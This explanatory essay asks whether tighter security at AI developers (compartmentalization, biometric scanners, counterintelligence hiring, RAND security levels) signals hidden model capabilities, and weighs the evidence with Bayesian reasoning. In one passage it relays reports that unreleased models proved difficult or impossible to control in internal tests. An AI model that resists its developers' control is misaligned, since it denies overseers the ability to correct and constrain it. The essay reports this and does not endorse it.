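# Tightened security and compartmentalization at AI companies as a sign of hidden capabilities

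## What AI companies guard and why outsiders watch their security

A frontier developer is a company that trains some of the most capable AI models in existence. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best known. Over the past few years, leading developers have become more guarded. They let fewer employees know about a given project, put biometric scanners on certain doors, vet and monitor their staff, and work more closely with national-security agencies. A security escalation is a marked rise in such measures over a short period. Some observers read an escalation as a sign that the company knows it has built something no rival has.

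An AI company owns several things worth stealing, and outsiders cannot easily tell which of them tighter security is meant to protect. The security can still look like a sign of hidden capabilities, because people protect what they value.

### What a company can lose

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies the file containing them can run the model. RAND (2024), an American nonprofit research organization, cited estimates that training cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model cost under half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words), so a thief who gets the file avoids nearly all of the expense. RAND counted 38 ways to get it. Many are ordinary hacking, such as exploiting software that nobody has updated or tricking an employee out of a password. Others are spying methods such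 as bribery, extortion and getting an agent hired, and the list also includes armed break-in.

The large size of model weights helps companies protect them. Frontier weights already took up terabytes in 2024, so a company can keep every copy on a few guarded servers, let staff use the model through an interface that never exposes the weights, and limit how fast data can leave the machines.

Algorithmic secrets, the unpublished methods for training or running models, have no such bulk. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), describes them as scattered across code, documents, chat channels and people's heads. Some can be passed on in a few sentences. The experts consulted for the study ranked spying through people as the top threat, and their concerns included employees simply talking too freely at a conference or a party. Leopold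 Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, also complained about loose talk in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, but he thought the problem could be solved. He pointed out that quantitative trading firms keep secrets that an employee could give away in an hour's conversation, and guessed that only dozens of people at a company really need the details of any one breakthrough. This is the argument for compartmentalization, limiting knowledge of a project to people cleared for it, even within the company.

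Stolen weights can be used immediately, while a stolen method is worth little to someone without chips, data and engineers. But a well-equipped rival can apply a stolen method to every model it trains from then on. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a measurement showing that, between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a company whose methods were a year ahead of a rival's would need roughly a third of the rival's computing power for the same result.

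Some valuable know-how falls outside both categories. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. According to the US Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Ding moved more than two thousand pages from Google's network to a personal cloud account over roughly a year while founding an AI company in China. The pages dealt with Google's custom chips and the software that links thousands of them into one supercomputer. Ding did not have to break in because he worked there. Companies use the term "insider risk" for the danger that an employee or contractor steals, leaks or sabotages.

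A rival can also copy much of what a model does without breaking into the company's servers, by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes more than 16 million exchanges with the company's model Claude, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Securing the model's weights would not have prevented this. To defend against distillation, Anthropic used software that detects suspicious patterns of use, checked accounts more strictly, and shared what it learned with other companies. Distillation requires a model's answers, though, so outsiders cannot use it to copy an unreleased model they have no access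 to.

Finally, AI companies guard the plans (launch dates, product designs, deals under negotiation) and customer data that any technology company holds. These leak in ordinary ways, such as through a badly configured database or an exposed password. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), a commentary on unreleased models, lists some similar lapses. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications and learned how its researchers design models. In January 2025 security researchers found a way into DeepSeek's databases, and that July a US government employee accidentally exposed access to at least 52 internal models at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

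These routes require different defenses. A cap on data leaving a server protects weights but doesn't stop an employee from revealing secrets over dinner. Compartmentalization protects methods and plans, though it is of little use against fraudulent customers. A company's security measures are therefore a clue to what it fears losing, but a weak one, because a locked room can hold a server, a whiteboard or a product prototype.

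### The RAND security levels

RAND's 2024 study also introduced the scale that people in the field now use to compare defenses. The scale has five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each defined by the strongest attacker it should stop. The figures below are for a single operation against a single company.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
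| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and the company's own insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or one insider with far less money but real access |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million |
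| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, some years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion |

RAND's definitions say that a system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" thwart the attacker that level is meant to stop, or most of that attacker's operations at SL2 and SL4. For SL5, RAND required only that someone could plausibly claim as much. In 2024 it judged SL5 out of reach and expected that companies would need help from the national security community to reach it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, from May 2026, is a first attempt to turn that level into a standard for data centers.

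RAND drew up the original security levels for model weights, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended them to algorithmic secrets, with compartmentalization as the organizing principle. At the second level, companies make a habit of telling only the teams that need to know. The third adds formal compartments with codewords, access lists and their own nondisclosure agreements. The fourth separates compartments with encryption, protects the most sensitive areas with biometric scanners, and requires staff to report relationships and follow strict rules on foreign travel. The fifth bars anyone from working in more than one top compartment and may include living quarters on site. The milder forms of restricting who knows about a project are therefore close to ordinary good practice, and only the severe forms point to a company that expects to be targeted by a foreign intelligence service.

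Even then, the level describes the expected attacker and doesn't show how capable the models are. The researchers left each company to decide which secrets to protect, and said a company might reasonably keep its weights at the fourth level and its methods at the second. They also advised any company that may one day need the top two levels to start early, because shielding buildings and vetting staff can take years. A company that follows this advice will tighten its security well before it has anything extraordinary to protect.

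### Why outsiders look for indirect signs

Outsiders study AI companies' security because the companies do not release models as soon as they finish them. Every well-known model spends months as an internal model, one that the company uses or tests itself but has not released. AI Frontiers gave the example of an OpenAI system that had reached gold-medal standard in the world's leading mathematics competition and that the company planned to hold back for months. Companies delay release partly for safety testing and partly for commercial reasons, since a model that speeds up a company's own engineers is worth more, for a time, if competitors cannot buy access to it.

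By late 2026 the gap between internal and released models had become a public issue. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by the news site Axios on November 24, reported that both companies had internal models "far more powerful" than anything they had released. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates, who said that recent breakthroughs had shocked researchers and that the models had been difficult, if not impossible, to control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed the models could be released safely, and some wanted the companies to stop training new ones. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company had delayed training a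 recent model to allow for more security.

Two dozen sources is a lot for a story of this kind and makes it hard to dismiss, but they gave Mills only descriptions. The article contains no test results, no transcripts of what the models did, and no figure for the size of the gap, so a reader cannot tell a large advance from the usual lead of an unfinished product over the one on sale. Its best public evidence is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem that had stood for more than 150 years, which an Anthropic mathematician produced using an unreleased version of Claude. Outsiders can check the proof, so it establishes that a very strong internal model existed, but they can do so only because Anthropic chose to publish it. The sources also said that two competing companies had models of this kind at the same time, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that either is alone in the lead.

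A large hidden advance would matter most if the model could do AI research. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a study from the safety organization Apollo Research, argued that companies will use their strongest systems for this before anyone outside sees them, and that whoever is ahead would then pull further ahead. Suppose a company has a six-month capability lead, meaning that a rival would need six months to match what it can already do. If its internal models double the pace of its research, it makes two years' worth of progress in the next year while the rival makes one, and the lead grows to eighteen months. This assumes that the rival has no comparable help, since two companies with similar models would speed up together. Stix and colleagues feared that the process could give one company great power without anyone outside knowing. Aschenbrenner worried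 about theft at that point, because a state that stole a model able to automate AI research could start the same acceleration itself and erase the lead.

Governments, rivals and investors therefore have strong reasons to find out what the companies hold, but few direct ways to do so. Stix and colleagues quote the *International AI Safety Report* as saying that "very little is publicly known about internal deployments." Security is easier to observe, because a new scanner or a new rule about who may attend a meeting affects many people who know nothing of the research it protects, and some of them talk to reporters.

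### The inference in five steps

An observer has to accept five claims to conclude from a report of tighter security that a company has a unique capability.

1. The reported measure is real. The company did install the scanners or close off the project, and on roughly the scale and at the time that the report gives.
2. The measure reflects what the company is guarding. It does not come from something else, such as a recent leak, a new security chief, or the routine growth of a firm that has doubled its staff.
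3. What the company is guarding is a capability, as opposed to customer records, a chip design or a launch date.
4. No rival has that capability, as far as the company can tell.
5. The company is right about that.

If the first four claims hold, they establish what the company believes. Showing that the belief is true also requires the fifth claim, and the company itself may be badly informed about that one because its rivals hide their internal models too.

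Each claim presupposes the ones before it, so the uncertainty compounds. If an observer gives each of the five claims an 80 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, the chance that all five are true is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33 percent. If only the fourth claim's chance drops, to 20 percent, the overall chance falls to about 8 percent. These numbers are illustrative, and they measure only the support from this one line of reasoning. A company could have a remarkable internal model without tightening its security, so a hidden advance may exist even if one of the claims is false.

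## What companies have reportedly done, and how secure they are

Most of what the public knows about security inside AI companies comes from a handful of news investigations. The Financial Times published three, in July 2025, November 2026 and December 2026, and Reuters published two in November 2026. Other outlets repeated their findings, so a measure that is widely reported often has only one original source. The evidence that a reported measure is real, the first of the five claims, therefore depends largely on who spoke to those reporters.

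| Measure | Company | Date | Who vouches for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to projects only for cleared staff | OpenAI | Began in summer 2024, reported July 2025 | Anonymous people, to the Financial Times |
| Fingerprint scanners, offline computers, internet access only with approval | OpenAI | Reported July 2025 | Anonymous people, to the Financial Times |
| "Tented spaces," turnstiles, separate zones for meeting rooms | OpenAI | Reported November 2026 | An anonymous person, to the Financial Times |
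| A building that other staff cannot enter | Meta | Reported November 2026 | An anonymous person, to the Financial Times |
| Personnel vetting, access controls, insider-risk monitoring | Anthropic | Reported November 2026 | The company, to the Financial Times |
| Growth in counterintelligence hiring | Anthropic, OpenAI | 2024 to 2026 | Revelio Labs, a workforce data firm, through Reuters |
| A quarter of production engineers moved to security work | OpenAI | August 2026 | One anonymous person, to Reuters |
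| Restricted access to findings about encryption, tighter security around the strongest models | Anthropic, OpenAI | Announced December 5, 2026 | A joint company statement |
| Employees' passports held, foreign travel restricted | DeepSeek | Reported by mid-2025 | Press reports that name no source |

A company's own statement is good evidence that a security measure exists, but the company chooses the wording and tends to keep it vague. "Access controls" could mean almost anything. Anonymous insiders give details that companies leave out, but outsiders can't check them. The list of reported measures is also bound to be incomplete, because companies that handle espionage quietly don't announce their new security measures. IANS's *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (2026) summarizes New York Times reporting that described technology companies as "quietly grappling" with espionage.

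### Closed projects and closed rooms

OpenAI's security measures from 2024 and 2025 have been described in the most detail. Under a policy called information tenting, employees need clearance for a project before they can see its code and data or discuss it with the people working on it. While OpenAI was developing o1, codenamed Strawberry, team members had to check that a colleague also had clearance before discussing the model in shared office space.

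The first version of tenting was crude. "You either had everything or nothing," one person told the Financial Times, as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025). Teams found it harder to work together, and development slowed. The same person added that more people were gradually getting access to the things they needed, so OpenAI may already have been loosening tenting by the time the public heard about it.

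The company also installed fingerprint scanners at sensitive areas. Its internal systems can no longer connect to the internet unless someone has approved the connection, a policy called "deny by default." It also disconnected some machines from all outside networks, so a thief would need physical access to them or help from someone who has it.

It is less clear what those machines hold. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* connects the network rules to model weights, SiliconANGLE mentions only "critical data," and McKay's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* refers to the company's most sensitive technology. All three retell the same article. Even the most specific description, model weights, would apply to any model OpenAI has trained, so these reports don't show whether the company was guarding a particular capability.

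According to McKay, OpenAI's security changes began quietly in the summer of 2024 and sped up after DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025. They are easy to misdate because they became news in July 2025, about a year after they started. The Decoder reports that OpenAI described them as part of a broader investment in security, not a response to any specific incident. OpenAI and the anonymous sources agree that the company tightened its security, so that claim is well supported, but they disagree about why it did.

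On RAND's security scale for algorithmic secrets, codenamed projects with access lists belong to the third level and biometric scanners to the fourth. These measures alone do not put OpenAI at either level, because an attacker will use whichever route is still open.

In another report, in November 2026, the Financial Times said that OpenAI's offices had turnstiles and what the newspaper called tented spaces, and that the company kept its private and public meeting rooms in separate areas with different access rules. At Meta, the Superintelligence Lab, the company's unit for advanced AI, occupied a building in Menlo Park that other staff could not enter, and even senior vice-presidents needed approval to visit. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, notes that the newspaper cited a person familiar with each company's plans, but gives no date for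 the turnstiles or for the closing of Meta's building. The tented spaces may be a physical implementation of the 2024 policy, or they may be new, so outsiders cannot tell whether anything changed in 2026.

Anthropic told the Financial Times that it vets personnel strictly, controls access and monitors for insider risk. In the document it filed with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public, it wrote that people "seeking employment under false identities" had targeted it and would continue to, and it warned that states and competitors might put pressure on employees after they join. Investors can sue a company over a misleading filing or an omitted risk, so Anthropic had good reason to be truthful, but also to list every risk its lawyers could identify. The filing is strong evidence that impostors have applied for jobs at Anthropic, but much weaker evidence about how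 well the company screens them.

Most of what is publicly known about security at Google and xAI comes from lapses, such as Linwei Ding's theft from Google and the exposure of xAI's internal models. These cases show what the companies failed to protect at the time, but not what they tightened afterwards.

DeepSeek is the clearest Chinese case of tightened security. Its employees reportedly have to hand over their passports and can no longer travel freely abroad, according to The Decoder, and the Chinese authorities have unofficially advised AI specialists in general to avoid the United States and allied countries. No American developer is known to go that far. Yet in January 2025, outside researchers found DeepSeek's databases open. A single strict measure is therefore a poor guide to how well a developer protects anything else.

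### Hiring people to watch the staff

Hiring is easier to track than security measures because companies have to advertise jobs. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, point out that AI companies guard their strategies closely, but anyone can read their hiring pages. An advertisement for a camera software engineer, for example, suggests that the company is planning a device with a camera. Postings for security jobs provide similar clues, and they come from the company itself.

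A copy of an Anthropic job advertisement on the site refresh.cv gives details of "insider-risk monitoring", a phrase that Anthropic left undefined. The company asked for at least eight years of experience in insider risk or corporate investigations and at least five years of conducting investigative interviews. The successful candidate would use software that gathers activity logs from across the company, detects sensitive data leaving it, and models each person's normal behavior to raise an alert when that changes. Huxiu's *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, adds that Anthropic's investigators look into outsiders' attempts to approach employees and hold "sensitive interviews" with staff when they think it necessary.

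OpenAI was hiring for similar work before the measures that the Financial Times described, and has since advertised a more senior role. Huxiu reports that in early 2024 the company advertised for an insider-risk investigator with at least three years' experience, at $140,000 to $275,000 a year. Another posting for the job, OpenAI's *Insider Risk Investigator*, required five years. By late 2026 the company was seeking a senior global security investigator with eight years' experience and a US government security clearance, at a base salary of up to $500,000. This investigator would also examine suppliers, hardware and software.

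Huxiu cites press reports that OpenAI's security team searched the personal phones of three safety researchers during a leak investigation, and that the company dismissed them in October 2026. All three denied leaking.

The most widely quoted evidence of an escalation is a count of hires. It goes back to Revelio Labs, whose data Reuters compiled for an article on November 12, 2026. Ma (2026), in *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence*, repeated the figures in Fortune two days later:

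| Counterintelligence hires | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to mid-November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | 14 | 33 |
| OpenAI | not given | 9 | 22 |
| Nvidia | not given | not given | 16 |

Huxiu's summary misdates Anthropic's nine hires to 2023, although the body of the article gives the right year. It is also unclear whether Revelio counted hires or job openings. Ma writes that Anthropic hired 33 employees "for counterintelligence functions," while Huxiu's wording could mean either 33 hires or 33 openings. Openings could far outnumber hires in this field, because demand for people with the right experience exceeds supply, according to a former Secret Service agent who spoke to Reuters.

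The number of counterintelligence hires did increase. Anthropic's rose by a factor of 2.4 between 2025 and 2026, with six weeks of 2026 still to go. But Ma doesn't say how large the companies are. If, hypothetically, Anthropic's total hiring had doubled over the same period, counterintelligence's share of it would have grown by less than a fifth.

OpenAI's count also rose by a factor of 2.4. With numbers this small the match may be a coincidence, but a cause that affected both companies at once would explain it better than a secret held by only one of them. Nvidia's 16 hires also suggest a shared cause, since Nvidia makes the chips that AI companies use and was recruiting from the same small pool of people.

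### What an intruder could still reach

Despite these measures, there is a good deal of evidence that the companies remain easy to steal from. The fullest account is of OpenAI, in *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters article carried by AsiaOne. Reuters spoke to five people familiar with the company's security practices. Staff had raised concerns with executives and the board since before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. Some concluded that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security. They believed the controls were lax enough for outsiders, including foreign governments, to obtain sensitive information fairly easily.

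Their main example was OpenAI, which kept most of its code in a single repository, called a monorepo. Anyone with access to the code could see technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. The repository was so large and tangled that an intruder might once have struggled to find anything useful. AI agents can now read through that much material, so the repository is less secure than it used to be, even if nobody has changed its settings. OpenAI had also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack, widely used services for sharing code and messages.

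In October 2026, federal prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recorder in a conference room. In a court filing, they allege that the engineer had also used an AI tool for employees to look up documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. If so, a tool meant to make employees' work easier also made it easier for someone with another purpose to find internal information.

OpenAI disputed much of this account. Its spokesperson, Elana Widmann, called the company one of the most targeted organizations in the world and said it invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states. OpenAI said it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the monorepo excludes the model weights and some of its code. OpenAI and one of the five sources also said the company had restricted access to sensitive work.

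This account and the one from July 2025, in which OpenAI had walled off code, data and conversation, can both be true if tenting covered a few projects and most of the others stayed in the common repository. OpenAI's reply suggests roughly that. The Reuters sources were also describing several years, so some of their complaints may predate the tenting. OpenAI could compartmentalize its most secret work without restricting most of what an ordinary engineer could open, so confirming that a measure is real doesn't establish how much of the company it covers.

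Thibault Sottiaux, a senior OpenAI executive in charge of product development, took over an effort to secure the company's internal systems. In August 2026 he moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security infrastructure, according to a single Reuters source. OpenAI's quoted reply does not mention the figure. If the figure is accurate, this is the largest sacrifice of any measure listed here, because those engineers would otherwise have been working on the products that OpenAI sells.

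The timing of the reassignment was also suggestive. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that on September 1, OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached the "critical" threshold for cybersecurity abilities and that only trusted testers would at first get the most powerful of them. A reader who had heard about the engineers in August could have correctly guessed that something like this was coming, but possibly for the wrong reason. Employees had complained about the repository for years, and nothing in the Reuters account connects the reassignment to Astra.

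Huxiu reports that a security firm called Cathedral, taking part in Anthropic's program for finding vulnerabilities, targeted the outside software that Anthropic uses for personnel, customer records and IT. In under 12 hours, Cathedral's AI agent reached meeting notes, salaries, job offers and Slack messages about Anthropic's most advanced models. Anthropic said that the test had touched a "limited" set of systems and had not reached weights or code. That is reassuring about the weights, but less so about algorithmic secrets, which a researcher can reveal in a chat message.

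### At or below the third level

On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported on assessments that used the RAND scale. Two people familiar with the matter said that OpenAI and Anthropic were both at or just below SL3. Brianna Rosen, who once worked at the White House's National Security Council and has examined both companies' security, told the newspaper that "Anthropic and OpenAI are not even fully at Rand SL-3" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Reuters could not independently verify the report.

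SL3 is meant to stop industrial spies and insiders, so a company just below it may lose its weights to a competitor's agent or a disgruntled engineer, not just to a foreign intelligence service. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Faisal and Mehta, 2026) is too generous to such a company when it explains the finding as protection that works against criminals and fails against states.

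Anthropic objected that RAND had carried out the assessments without access to its internal systems. The complaint is fair, since an outside assessor can miss defenses that a company keeps secret. But the assessor can just as easily miss weaknesses like OpenAI's repository, which became known only because people who had worked with it talked about it.

Anthropic had already acknowledged weaknesses in its own security in a risk report published on August 14, 2026. The report covers February to July and runs to 186 pages, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). As Faisal relays it, Anthropic acknowledged that its security was not good enough for models as capable as Claude Opus 4 or stronger. It listed as "out of scope" for its current safeguards both sophisticated insiders and states that chain together software flaws nobody else has discovered, and added that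 no frontier developer meets that bar. Companies seldom volunteer that their security is weak, so this admission deserves more weight than the anonymous assessments, at least for Anthropic. Its remark about other developers deserves less, because Anthropic cannot inspect their systems either.

In the same document, Anthropic disclosed that it had an unreleased model more capable than its Claude Mythos 5, as SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reported that day. The company was therefore telling the public both that this model existed and that a determined state could probably steal it.

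### Strong models behind weak security

Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, pointed to the mismatch between what AI companies say about the risks of their models and what they spend on security. A skeptic could take that mismatch as a sign that the companies do not believe their own warnings, or argue that they have no extraordinary model because they would guard one like a state secret and their security falls well short of that.

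The events of early December 2026 count heavily against this reading. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, which Anthropic (2026) published on December 5, says that researchers at the two companies separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did so "in recent months" while testing unreleased models, and reported the weaknesses to the US government, which referred to the discoveries in a public warning on December 2. Mehta writes of software that can break certain encryption standards. The companies are more cautious and say that the weaknesses are no immediate threat to the public. Even by their account, both had models that could find flaws in the mathematics behind everyday encryption. Two days after the government's warning, the Financial Times reported that both companies were at or below SL3.

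Security lags behind capability for fairly ordinary reasons. Rosen says better protection would require companies to isolate their systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and restrict what employees can see. Mehta notes that these steps could slow the development of new models, as tenting slowed OpenAI's teams. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote in a post that Reuters quoted that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security." A company that believes it is slightly ahead has the most to lose from a delay, so it may put off measures that would protect its lead.

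Some of the work also takes a long time, even for a company in a hurry. According to the joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to move their own systems to newer encryption several years from now. After the discoveries, they moved the date up to the first half of 2027, with critical systems to finish earlier. Until then, some of their systems presumably still depend on the older kind of cryptography, in which their own models have found weaknesses.

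A company's level of security therefore reveals little about how capable its models are. Developers with very strong models are at or below the middle of the RAND scale, and a developer with unremarkable models could be there too. A change in security can be more informative. If a company suddenly fixes weaknesses it has tolerated for years, something has changed its view of whether they are worth fixing, and a new capability is one possible cause.

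To interpret a change in security, an observer needs to know how secure the company was before. Reassigning a quarter of the production engineers would be startling at a company that already met SL4, but it may be an overdue fix at one whose staff could browse each other's projects. The observer also needs to know when each change happened, and the reports often don't say. OpenAI's tenting has an approximate start date, the reassignment is dated to a month, and the Revelio figures are annual. For the turnstiles, Meta's closed building and Anthropic's vetting, the only date available is when a newspaper described them.

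Anthropic and OpenAI have explained one measure in the catalogue. *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) quotes at length from their joint statement, in which they wrote, "We have restricted access to these findings, tightened security around our most capable models." The companies mention the tightening and the capability together, but they declined to publish their methods or the exact timing of the discoveries, and they did not say when the tightening began. Outsiders learned of both the capability and the tightening in the same week, from the companies and the government, and cannot tell whether anyone monitoring the companies' security would have noticed a change beforehand.

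## When a security measure counts as evidence of a capability

An observation is evidence for a hypothesis if it is more probable when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable it is. Suppose AI companies with a secret breakthrough tighten their security twice as often as companies without one. A report of tighter security then has a likelihood ratio of 2 and gives some support to the idea of a breakthrough. If both kinds of company tighten security equally often, the ratio is 1 and the report is not evidence of a breakthrough.

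How strongly tightened security suggests a hidden breakthrough depends on how much more often companies tighten security when they have one than when they have nothing new. The inference can feel strong simply because the first case is easy to picture, while the rate in the second is harder to picture and harder to find out.

### Bayes' rule and a worked example

Bayes' rule turns a likelihood ratio into a probability. In its odds form, it is:

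posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false, so a probability of 10 percent means odds of 1 to 9. The prior odds are an observer's odds before seeing the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards.

Suppose an observer gives a 10 percent chance to the hypothesis that a company has recently gained a capability it thinks no rival has. The observer then reads that the company has tightened its security. Suppose also that such a report has a 60 percent chance of appearing if the hypothesis is true and a 30 percent chance if it is false. All the inputs in this example are illustrative, because nobody has measured them. The likelihood ratio is 60/30, or 2. The posterior odds are 2 to 9, a probability of 2/11, or about 18 percent.

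Counting companies gives the same answer. Of 1,000 imaginary companies, 100 have the capability, and news reports describe a security escalation at 60 of them. Reports also describe an escalation at 270 of the 900 companies without the capability. So 60 of the 330 companies in the news have the capability, or about 18 percent. The 270 reports cover every other cause of such a story, from a reporter's mistake to a routine upgrade.

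The result changes a great deal with the circumstances:

| What the observer learns | Chance if the company has the capability | Chance if it does not | Likelihood ratio | Probability afterwards, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company has escalated its security | 60% | 30% | 2 | 18% |
| It did so just after catching a spy | 90% | 85% | 1.06 | 10.5% |
| It did so alone, with no known trigger | 40% | 5% | 8 | 47% |

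A company that has just caught a spy will almost certainly tighten its security, whatever it has to protect. OpenAI was in a similar position in late 2026. In October it disclosed that it had found the recorder in its conference room, and on November 2 it announced a security sprint involving outside researchers, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings* (2026). Anyone who knew about the recorder should have expected a response like this, so the sprint was very weak evidence about OpenAI's models.

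The spy example keeps the prior at 10 percent, which assumes that the spy's presence is not itself evidence of a hidden capability. That is roughly right if spies target all large companies, and Constantin quotes the chief executive of Strider, an intelligence firm, as saying that Big Tech is a target "in the same way" as countries are. If spies prefer companies with something special, the prior would need to be higher.

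An isolated escalation with no known trigger has a probability of 40 percent if the company is hiding a capability and 5 percent if it isn't. An ordinary escalation is more probable in both cases, at 60 and 30 percent, but it is much weaker evidence because only the ratio between the two probabilities matters. The 5 percent may be too low, because outsiders know only the triggers that companies disclose. If they had noticed new locks at OpenAI after the company found the recorder but before it told anyone, they would have seen no trigger. If undisclosed triggers are common enough to raise the 5 percent to 20, the ratio drops from 8 to 2 and the probability of a hidden capability drops from 47 percent back to 18.

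The conclusion also depends on the observer's prior. Someone who initially puts the chance of a hidden capability at 1 percent ends at about 2 percent after an ordinary report and at 7 percent after an isolated, unexplained escalation. Someone who starts at 50 percent ends at 67 and 89 percent, respectively. Two people can therefore agree on how strong the evidence from a lockdown is and still disagree about how likely the company is to have a hidden capability.

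*Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection* (2026) deals with the same difficulty in another field, judging whether an author has used AI against the rules. Its example is a watermark, a hidden pattern that identifies model-written text. The watermark is highly informative if the publisher forbids model-written prose, but uninformative if the publisher allows authors to draft with AI and disclose it. How informative a fingerprint reader is likewise depends on what security the company had before. The paper recommends that anyone reporting a probability also state the prior, the evidence used and the evidence missing.

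The observer also has to keep the hypothesis fixed. After Anthropic and OpenAI had announced their findings about encryption, news of tighter security could barely raise the probability that either company had a strong internal model. It could still be evidence about whether one of them thought it had something the other lacked, but that is a different hypothesis with a much lower prior probability.

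### Counting one program three times

OpenAI's reported measures included fingerprint readers, tenting and offline systems. Together they show only that one company had one security program with several parts. If an observer instead treated them as three separate signs, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, the combined ratio would be 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. The posterior odds would be 8 to 9, a probability of 47 percent, compared with 18 percent if the program were counted once with a ratio of 2. The example gives the same 47 percent for an isolated escalation with no known trigger.

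Multiplying the likelihood ratios for several security measures is correct only if the measures are independent both among companies with the capability and among companies without it. In each group, companies with fingerprint readers must be no more likely than the rest to have offline systems. Security measures don't meet this condition, because a company that hires a security chief and gives the new department a budget will probably buy several at once, whatever its reasons.

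The weight of each further measure depends on how much more probable it is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false, given the measures the observer already knows about. Suppose a company that has begun restricting projects also installs fingerprint readers 80 percent of the time if it has the capability and 75 percent if it doesn't. The readers then contribute a factor of 80/75, or about 1.07. If the offline systems contribute another factor of 1.07, the total ratio is 2 × 1.07 × 1.07, or about 2.3, and the probability is 20 percent. The two extra measures have raised the probability by two percentage points rather than 29.

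A later measure can still be significant evidence of a capability if it comes from a new decision or is too severe for a routine security program. A likely example of such a severe measure is on-site living quarters, which RAND researchers list at the top security level for algorithmic secrets.

News coverage can lead observers to make the same mistake. The July 2025 articles about OpenAI all retold a single report, so the number of articles doesn't make it more certain that the measures exist. Three reporters with separate sources would make it more certain, but they would only confirm that the company had tightened its security, and the observer would still have to work out why.

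### Signals and indices

A security measure's strength as evidence depends partly on whether the company wanted outsiders to know about it. Robert Jervis, a political scientist who studied how states judge one another, drew the standard distinction between signals and indices in a 1970 book. Snyder's 2000 profile, *Robert Jervis*, describes a signal as an indication of intent that takes little effort to give, and an index as evidence that is too difficult to fake or too much a part of what the actor is. For example, a promise of peace is a signal, while an army's lack of trucks to cross a border is closer to an index.

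In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the economist Michael Spence borrowed the words "index" and "signal" from Jervis but used them a little differently. For Spence, an index is a characteristic that a person cannot alter, such as age, and a signal is one that a person can, such as education. A security measure is a signal in Spence's sense because the company chooses it. Whether it is also an index in Jervis's sense depends on how hard it would be to fake.

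Spence's main result concerns when a signal separates one kind of person from another. In his example, some workers are worth 1 to an employer and others 2. The employer cannot tell them apart before hiring, but can see how much education they have. Counting effort as well as money, a level y of education costs the less productive workers y and the more productive workers y/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone who reaches a required level, y*, and 1 to everyone else.

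A less productive worker ends up with 2 − y* with the education and 1 without it, so these workers skip it if y* is above 1. A more productive worker ends up with 2 − y*/2 with the education, which is better than 1 if y* is below 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore sorts the workers perfectly, even though education in this example makes nobody more productive. If education cost both groups the same, they would all make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing.

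Fingerprint readers cost about the same whether or not a company has a breakthrough. Compartmentalization slows research, which may even hurt a company with a breakthrough more. Considering only costs, tighter security therefore fails Spence's condition.

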